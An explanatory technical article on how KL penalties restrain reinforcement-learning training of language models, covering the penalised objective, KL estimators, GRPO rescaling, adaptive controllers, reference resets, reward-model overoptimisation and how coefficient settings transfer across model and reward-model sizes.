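# Tuning KL coefficients, adaptive controllers and reference resets across model scales

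## How a KL penalty works and what can be tuned

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they can subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference, usually the same model before that training began, which limits how far training can change the model. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) adopted the method from earlier work on dialogue and sequence models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) still describes it as the most popular way to restrain training on human preferences. Developers who train models on mathematics and code now often leave the penalty out.

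### The policy, the reference model and the reward

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is compared with a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy taken after fine-tuning on example responses and before reinforcement learning.

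Reinforcement learning also needs a score for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model provides it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs from a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. They showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model to predict which summary each person would prefer. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary, which is about 88% for a gap of 2 points.

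A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one, so it needs no preference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the common form, in which the reward is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Reward models only approximate what people want, and training can exploit their errors. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because the reward model happens to score them highly. Unlike an overfitted model, which has memorised its training examples, an overoptimised policy earns higher reward on new prompts too, but that reward is a flawed measure of quality.

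### One training step in PPO and GRPO

Most of the evidence on KL penalties comes from two training algorithms. The older is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, each step begins with the current policy generating a batch of responses, which the reward model scores. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward at each point in a response. The advantage is the actual result minus the expected one. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

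PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, which could push the policy too far on stale data. Clipping prevents this. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, instead samples a group of responses to each question (64 in its own training run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, moves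 the policy on that question.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes throughout training, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which is normally fixed. The policy can therefore move far from the reference in small steps that each stay within the clipping range.

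### The penalised objective

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference model. For one prompt, with the sum running over all possible responses y,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy after some training gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Then

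KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

If the two distributions agree, the divergence is zero. If the policy puts everything on A, it reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this reference. The order also matters, since swapping π and ρ with the same numbers gives 0.22. Sources disagree on the names for the two directions. Lambert calls the version in the formula the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses "forward KL" for the same expression.

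Nobody can sum over every possible response of a real model, so training software estimates the divergence from sampled responses. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the two probabilities. In the example, it is +0.47 whenever A is sampled and −0.92 whenever B is, which averages to 0.19 but varies widely and can be negative. *DeepSeekMath* uses a different estimate, ρ/π − ln(ρ/π) − 1, which is about 0.09 for A and 0.58 for B. It has the same average and is never negative.

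The training objective then combines the two quantities:

maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Suppose response A earns a reward of 1 and response B earns 0. Staying at the reference gives an expected reward of 0.5. Moving to 0.8/0.2 raises it to 0.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.02, which leaves a total of 0.78, so moving is better than staying. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.39 and the total drops to 0.41, so staying is better. For any β in between, the best distance to move can be calculated with an exact formula.

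The example also shows that β has a unit, reward per nat. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the same β is ten times weaker relative to the reward. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

PPO and GRPO also apply the penalty in different places. In RLHF with PPO, developers usually subtract it from the reward at each token, so it affects the value model's estimates and the advantages. GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so it doesn't change the advantages.

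### What the penalty is for, and what it costs

The best-known purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A reward model learns from responses that people have compared, which come mostly from the starting model or something close to it. Its scores are unreliable for responses very different from these. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons for their penalty. The other was to preserve variety by discouraging the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response.

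The KL penalty is also meant to preserve what the model could already do. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The same reasoning applies to abilities that the reward never tests. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on data from the new task. This is good evidence that drift predicts forgetting, but weaker evidence for the penalty, because the same experiments found that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions near the starting model anyway.

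The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not repair it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy confined to a small region still maximises the faulty reward inside it. This seems right, and it helps explain why the penalty has become less common in training with verifiable rewards, where there is less reward error to protect against.

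A KL penalty makes gains in reward slower or smaller. Ziegler and colleagues plotted this tradeoff for a 124-million-parameter model with an automatic sentiment score as its reward. Policies allowed to move further from the reference model reached higher reward but wrote less natural text. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a more recent case, a recipe called TMax for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero in the final version.

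In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the KL penalty's drawback to its combination with clipping, which requires the policy to stay near both the reference model and its own recent version. As the recent version moves away from the reference, the region near both shrinks and good policies fall outside it. They tried PPO with a second penalty for moving away from the current policy, which amounts to using a blend of the starting model and the current policy as the reference. Judged by another language model, their two variants beat the starting model in 88% and 90% of comparisons on a helpfulness task, against 81% for ordinary PPO. The variants also reached higher reward at a given KL, so a weaker restraint alone does not explain the gain.

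### Three things to set

The first choice is the coefficient, β. A developer picks a value, holds it constant and accepts whatever divergence (the realised KL) results. β alone does not determine the realised KL. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare.

Their remedy was to have the developer set a target KL, in nats, instead of β. An adaptive controller then raises β when the actual KL is above the target and lowers β when it is below. Schulman and colleagues had already used such a rule for a related penalty that limits how far each update moves from the previous policy. They reasoned that a single β rarely suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run.

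The developer can also choose whether to keep the reference model frozen throughout training or replace it with a recent copy of the policy. This replacement is called a reference reset, and the penalty starts again from zero after it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, in the limit, training through k successive references resembles training once with β divided by k. Two runs that report the same β may therefore be constrained very differently if only one of them uses resets.

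### Four meanings of "scale"

Whether a setting survives a change of scale depends on what has grown, and "scale" can refer to at least four things.

Scale usually means policy size. Lambert suggests that larger policies have more room to raise their reward while staying at a smaller KL. If so, the same β would produce a different realised KL on a larger model. Larger models also tend to answer correctly more often at the start of training, which changes the spread of rewards within a GRPO group and therefore the size of the advantages that the penalty has to offset.

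Reward-model size can also affect how far the policy can safely move from the reference, because a larger reward model may stay accurate further away. Experiments do not always separate this effect from that of policy size. Stiennon and colleagues trained at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and at each size the policy, reward model and value model were equally large. People preferred the larger system's summaries, but the comparison cannot show how much each model's size contributed. With verifiable rewards, there is no learned reward model to scale.

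Run length also matters, because a short tuning run may stop long before the policy reaches the distance at which reward and penalty balance. It then tests β only under the conditions found early in a long run. Final runs can be much longer than tuning runs. The final reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, took about five days, and its developers later continued the best one for another 21 days.

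Response length causes the most confusion, because the KL divergence of a response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Ziegler and colleagues ran one experiment with a target of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the same target would allow less than a thousandth of a nat per token. For the same drift per token, the penalty is about four hundred times as large over the long response, while the reward for a correct answer is still 1. Software that logs the average per token, following GRPO's formula, will also report a far smaller number than software that logs the sum. A target KL copied from one to the other would be wrong by a factor of the response length. The coefficient is less affected by this error, because GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by the length.

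### Why people copy settings from small models

The practical problem is the amount of compute that tuning takes. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. The Tülu 3 team, which developed an open recipe for this stage of training, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations at 7 billion parameters before it had a final model. Few organisations could run that many at 405 billion, the size of another model in the family. Theory is little help, since the Olmo 3 developers write that they have to run multiple experiments to find good settings for each base model.

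People tune settings such as β on a small model and copy the values to the large one. Copying β is sound if the same value leads to about the same realised KL at both sizes, and if that much KL is as safe and useful for the large model as for the small one. The objective doesn't guarantee either condition.

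## What theory says about the size of the coefficient

If a policy could represent any distribution over responses, and training always reached the best one, β, the rewards and the reference model would determine the realised KL. The formula for this ideal case explains why the same β can suit one model but not another. Real training departs from this ideal because software computes the penalty's gradient in different ways and runs stop early.

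### The optimal policy

For one prompt, write r(y) for the reward of response y. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Both Lambert and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · (ln π*(y) − ln ρ(y) + ln Z). Putting this in place of the reward in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

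(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy. KL(π ‖ π*) is zero if the policy equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.62 at β = 2, 0.80 at β = 0.72 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

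Under the formula, the optimal policy's odds between any two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 2 points and β at 0.5, the odds favouring the better response become about 55 times what they were under the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, since the gaps stay the same. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula. Normalising the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes most of this dependence on scale, but two reward models may still differ in scale on the unusual responses a policy finds later.

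### The same coefficient on weak and strong models

Putting rewards on the same scale does not make β comparable across models. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model succeeds with probability p. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which gives a success rate of

p* = p · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) )

and a KL divergence of

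p* · ln(p*/p) + (1 − p*) · ln( (1 − p*)/(1 − p) )

The table applies these formulas with β = 0.5. It is an illustration, not a measurement.

| Reference success rate | Optimal success rate | KL at the optimum (nats) | Upper limit on that KL at any β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The odds of success rise by a factor of 7.4 in every row, but the weakest model moves almost seven times as far from its reference as the strongest. If larger models start with higher success rates on the same questions, an unchanged β will give them a smaller KL.

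Dymetman also works backwards from a target success rate to β. A 90% success rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs an infinite β, which keeps it unchanged. He suggests that developers choose a target success rate, estimate the reference model's rate from a batch of samples and calculate β from the two.

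This would work well for a single question, but a training set mixes easy and hard ones. A model that solves half of its questions 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time has an average success rate of 50%, as in the middle row of the table. But with β at 0.5, its optimal average is only 53%, because the easy questions have almost no room to improve and the hard ones rise from 1% to 7%. So two models with the same benchmark score may need quite different coefficients.

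The last column of the table is −ln p. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions. Moving further than −ln p from the reference cannot raise the success rate, which is already 100%. When β is exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly scores the same, so there is no single optimal policy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, study a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. They find that a vanishingly small penalty preserves the original proportions among strategies that work, while with no penalty the policy collapses onto the working strategies that were most likely at the start.

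### How GRPO rescales the reward

GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, but not the KL penalty. With a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the current policy's success rate on the question. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the effect on the optimum. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. This is equivalent to dividing β by the same factor, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward as the success rate rises from 50% towards 100%.

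The factor is also 3.3 at a success rate of 10%, so the relative penalty is strongest at 50% and weaker above and below that. GRPO's rescaling therefore cannot correct for the difference between weak and strong models. It applies the same factor to a question the model solves 10% of the time as to one it solves 90% of the time, although the first leaves far more room to improve.

Because p changes during training, the optimum moves. Mroueh describes this as a sequence in which each step finds the best policy for the current p, and the new success rate sets the next rescaling. For a question that starts at 50%, β = 5 leads to a stable success rate of about 60%. With β = 0.5, one exact step raises success to 98%, the higher rate weakens the penalty further, and the next step raises success to nearly 100%. With plain 0/1 rewards and the same coefficient, success would stop at 88%. Mroueh proves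 that any stable success rate is higher than the reference model's, though the analysis leaves out clipping.

### Tokens and whole responses

In all these formulas, KL means the divergence for the whole response, summed over its tokens. A drift of 0.001 nats per token over 8,000 tokens adds up to 8 nats, and β multiplies that total. If a program averages the penalty over the tokens but doesn't divide the reward by the token count, its effective coefficient for this response is 8,000 times smaller than the configured value.

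Under the −ln p limit, 8 nats is enough to raise a success rate of 1 in 3,000 to certainty. Most training questions start with much higher success rates, so if a policy has drifted 8 nats on them, most of the drift probably comes from changes the reward didn't require, such as changes in style.

### Estimators and where to put them

Software has to estimate the KL from samples, and most of it uses one of three formulas from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Practitioners call them k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled token or response,

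k1 = ln(π/ρ)

k2 = ½ · ( ln(π/ρ) )²

k3 = ρ/π − 1 + ln(π/ρ)

k1 and k3 are the two estimates described earlier, which both average to the true KL. k2 is slightly off. In the two-response example with the policy at 0.8 and 0.2, it averages 0.17 nats when the true value is 0.19. k1 is the noisiest, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a replacement partly for that reason.

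Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the KL does not guarantee a good gradient. A change in the policy affects the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect. Putting it in the reward captures only the second, because the training algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes penalised responses rarer. For k1, putting the estimate in the reward is enough, because the log-ratio part of the gradient averages to zero.

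Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at coefficients from 0.05 to 1. The table lists their results alongside the pull towards the reference model in the two-response example, again with policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The pull is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A, before multiplying by β.

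| Estimator and place | Average pull in the example | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some coefficients |
| k2 in the loss | 0.22 (correct) | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

When k1 is used in the loss, the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy, whatever the value of β. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports the same failure in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. With k1, the policy drifted freely and the gradients grew out of control, while training with k2 stayed smooth.

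With k3 in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy in the wrong direction. k3 is largest for response B, which the policy has already made rare, so penalising B makes it rarer still. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the bias and noise of the gradient. The example suggests, more specifically, that the penalty can cause collapse by pushing the policy away from the reference model.

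GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice this produces the gradient of the swapped divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π), and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result. Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, and close to it they pull the policy back almost equally strongly. But if the policy in the example moves far from the reference model and gives A a probability of 0.99, k3 in the loss pulls back more than ten times as strongly as the true KL. The optimal policy also gives A a lower probability with k3 in the loss, 0.81 instead of 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 instead of more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1. A coefficient tuned for PPO with k1 in the reward therefore has a different effect in GRPO, even on the same model.

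Tang and Munos add that the strength of this pull depends on an arbitrary choice in the formula. The term ρ/π − 1 averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise, so multiplying it by any number λ would still give a correct estimate of the KL. In the loss, however, that term supplies the entire pull, so changing λ to reduce noise would change the effective coefficient by the same factor.

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were about 16% and 4%. The correct gradient may explain the improvement. But the two penalties are not equally strong at the same β, and smaller coefficients did better in both set-ups, so part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty. A comparison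 at equal realised KL would separate the two explanations.

A token-by-token loss introduces another error in long responses because it ignores how each token affects the KL of later tokens. Even if the gradient is correct for each token, it is only part of the gradient for the whole response.

Large runs also tend to train on responses from a slightly outdated copy of the policy, to avoid waiting for new responses. According to PyTorch's documentation, the estimate from its k3 function is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution being measured. Shah and colleagues report that none of the four combinations has the right gradient on outdated responses, although k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised training.

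### Training stops before the optimum

Most runs stop well before they reach the optimum. In the two-response example, the penalty cancels a share of the reward's gradient equal to β times the distance the log-odds have moved. At β = 0.1, it cancels the whole gradient only after the log-odds have moved by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the run ends after a movement of 1, the penalty has never cancelled more than a tenth of the gradient, so halving β would hardly have changed the result. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine the realised KL far more than β does. Rules for scaling the learning rate with a network's width may keep the speed of training similar, but they don't change the optimum.

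Mroueh's own experiment fell well short of his formula's predictions. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with GRPO at β = 0.1. According to the formula, one exact step at this coefficient would raise even a 2% success rate on a question to almost 100%, but average success on the test questions rose from 21% to only 37.5%. Some of the shortfall must come from testing on questions outside the training set, but Mroueh also attributes it to computational and statistical errors. The distance to the predicted values stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

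Lambert shows curves from a GRPO run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million responses, the KL rose and then fluctuated, so something other than β limited how far the model moved.

How fast the policy moves also depends on the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient is close to zero if the penalised rewards of a policy's responses differ little. A reward model can rank responses correctly and still score them so similarly that training barely changes the policy. Two reward models can therefore lead to very different KL values with the same β and number of steps.

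Real policies cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman built a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the previous one, with a reward for matching the first symbol to the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences earn the reward, and the ideal policy spreads probability across all nine. At β = 0.2, the toy model put 97% of its probability on three of them, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. It also collapsed at small β when it was flexible enough to represent the ideal policy, so a more capable model may have the same problem.

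Two procedures with the same optimum can also produce different policies. Repeatedly resetting the reference is equivalent to using a smaller β at the optimum, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that resets achieved a significantly higher true reward in its experiments.

### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

The calculations so far assume the reward is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty protects true quality when the reward contains errors. They find that this depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

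Suppose the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. It keeps falling as the target becomes more extreme. If the tail were exponential, with probability exp(−t), either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

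Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is barely better than the reference model, because a tiny KL cannot change average quality much. No value of β rules out such policies, since the penalty shrinks toward zero while the reward grows. They expect that holding the KL at a target would probably fail too.

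The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the policy can be any distribution. It shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. The problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, as with a 0/1 check on the answer. Any model with a limited response length technically has bounded rewards, because it has a finite number of possible responses, but a few enormous scores could still cause much the same failure.

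The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined do not appear to be heavy-tailed. Scores from models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters looked roughly normal in most samples. They also searched for text that the 7-billion-parameter model would give an extreme score. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference model. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

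According to a theorem for light-tailed errors, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as β falls towards zero, provided the errors are independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit. A weaker penalty should therefore be harmless in the long run, but overoptimisation does occur with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the independence assumption fails, since the features that earn a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

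## Experiments with learned reward models of different sizes

How far a policy can move before its true quality starts to fall depends on the particular reward model's errors, so it can't be calculated from theory alone. The main experiments that measured this distance date from 2022 to 2024 and used the now-outdated models GPT-3, Llama 2 and Pythia (a family of small open models). Some enlarged only the policy, some only the reward model, and some both.

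### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, and optimised responses against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

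The experiments used two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. The KL coefficient β was zero in all but one set of PPO runs. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the distribution of selected responses still has a KL divergence from the starting model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

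With both methods the proxy score kept rising as the KL grew, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL, and a and b are fitted constants, the gain in gold score is roughly

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constant a sets how quickly the gold score rises, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors overtake the gains. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, and the PPO formula probably fails very close to zero. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

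The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Dividing the formula by its value at the peak removes both constants, so the same relative losses apply to every curve of this shape:

| KL reached, relative to the KL at the peak | Gain in gold score, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

A policy can end at half or double the best KL and lose less than a tenth of the gain. With bigger errors, overshooting the best KL loses much more of the gain than stopping short of it.

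### Larger reward models and more preference data

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained every proxy reward model on the same 90,000 labels. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In the PPO runs, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit the results for every proxy, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxies grew.

Because a/b appears in an exponent, a small change in b moves the peak a long way. If a/b is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats, and reducing b by a tenth moves it to about 106 nats. A KL budget (the KL at which a developer stops or holds a run) tuned with a small reward model is therefore too strict for a large one.

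More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. But Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, they prove that

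gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normally distributed rewards lies about σ · √(2 ln n) above the average. The data cannot identify anything better than the best response it covers, so raising K much above ln(2pM) adds nothing. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

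Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score at each M grew in line with √(ln M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). These fits concern only the height of the peak, so the rule for the budget still rests on the theory. Instead of training a policy, they selected or reweighted responses from one fixed 4-billion-parameter model, which keeps the KL much lower than PPO typically does.

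Training a new reward model partway through a run should allow a larger total KL. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to calculate the effect of splitting the total distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh preferences for each. If a and b stayed the same in every stage and the stage distances added up to d, the gain would rise by b · d · ln k. They did not test this prediction.

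### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

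The 6-billion-parameter policy reached a lower KL than the small policy after the same number of steps. A developer who reused the small policy's stopping KL would have stopped the large one near its peak, but reusing the number of steps would have stopped it too early.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that a KL budget can carry over to a larger policy, but it covers only two policy sizes. Both policies trained without a KL penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the same β would have brought them to the same KL.

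### The penalty compared with early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached, so a penalised run that levelled off at some KL had the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through that KL. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score.

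If this holds generally, developers can use whichever of a fixed coefficient, a controller or early stopping is most convenient, because all three only determine the final KL. Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long would reach about four times the KL.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO's clipping already slowed the policy's movement in all their runs, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The result also concerns average quality under one gold model, so a penalty might still preserve abilities that the gold model doesn't measure.

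### Two sweeps of the coefficient

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The researchers varied the KL coefficient β and had people rate the responses. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best around 0.01 and 0.02.

Ouyang and colleagues do not state which model size they used for this rating sweep. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to test batch size and run length, and also for a separate sweep of β that measured performance on public benchmarks, so they probably used it for the rating sweep too.

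Ouyang and colleagues reused the value at the other sizes, so policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters all trained with β = 0.02. They searched for a learning rate separately at each size, but tried only two for the largest policy because of the cost. Labellers preferred that policy's responses to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. So 0.02 worked at that size, but without a sweep there, we can't tell whether another value would have worked better.

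The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored all three policies, so differences in the reward model gave no reason to change β. Ouyang and colleagues also restrained the final models by mixing pretraining text into the updates, to prevent performance drops on public benchmarks. In the 1.3-billion-parameter benchmark sweep, they used only the KL penalty. The drops remained even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, and the reward fell sharply. A coefficient tuned alongside pretraining text may be too weak in a recipe without it.

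In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the reward model instead. They used PPO to train the same policy, Tülu 2 13B (a fine-tuned Llama 2), against reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 and evaluated the policies on 11 benchmarks.

With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped substantially as the KL coefficient β decreased. With the larger reward model, performance held up better at smaller coefficients, and one of these gave the best policy for that model. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

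The best β also depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, were highest at the lowest β, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell at low β. Ivison and colleagues point out that their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them raised scores from a GPT-4 judge. Tuning β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have led to a value that reduced GSM8K accuracy.

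Run length had a similar effect. Over three passes through the prompts with the larger reward model, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass, and scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half a pass.

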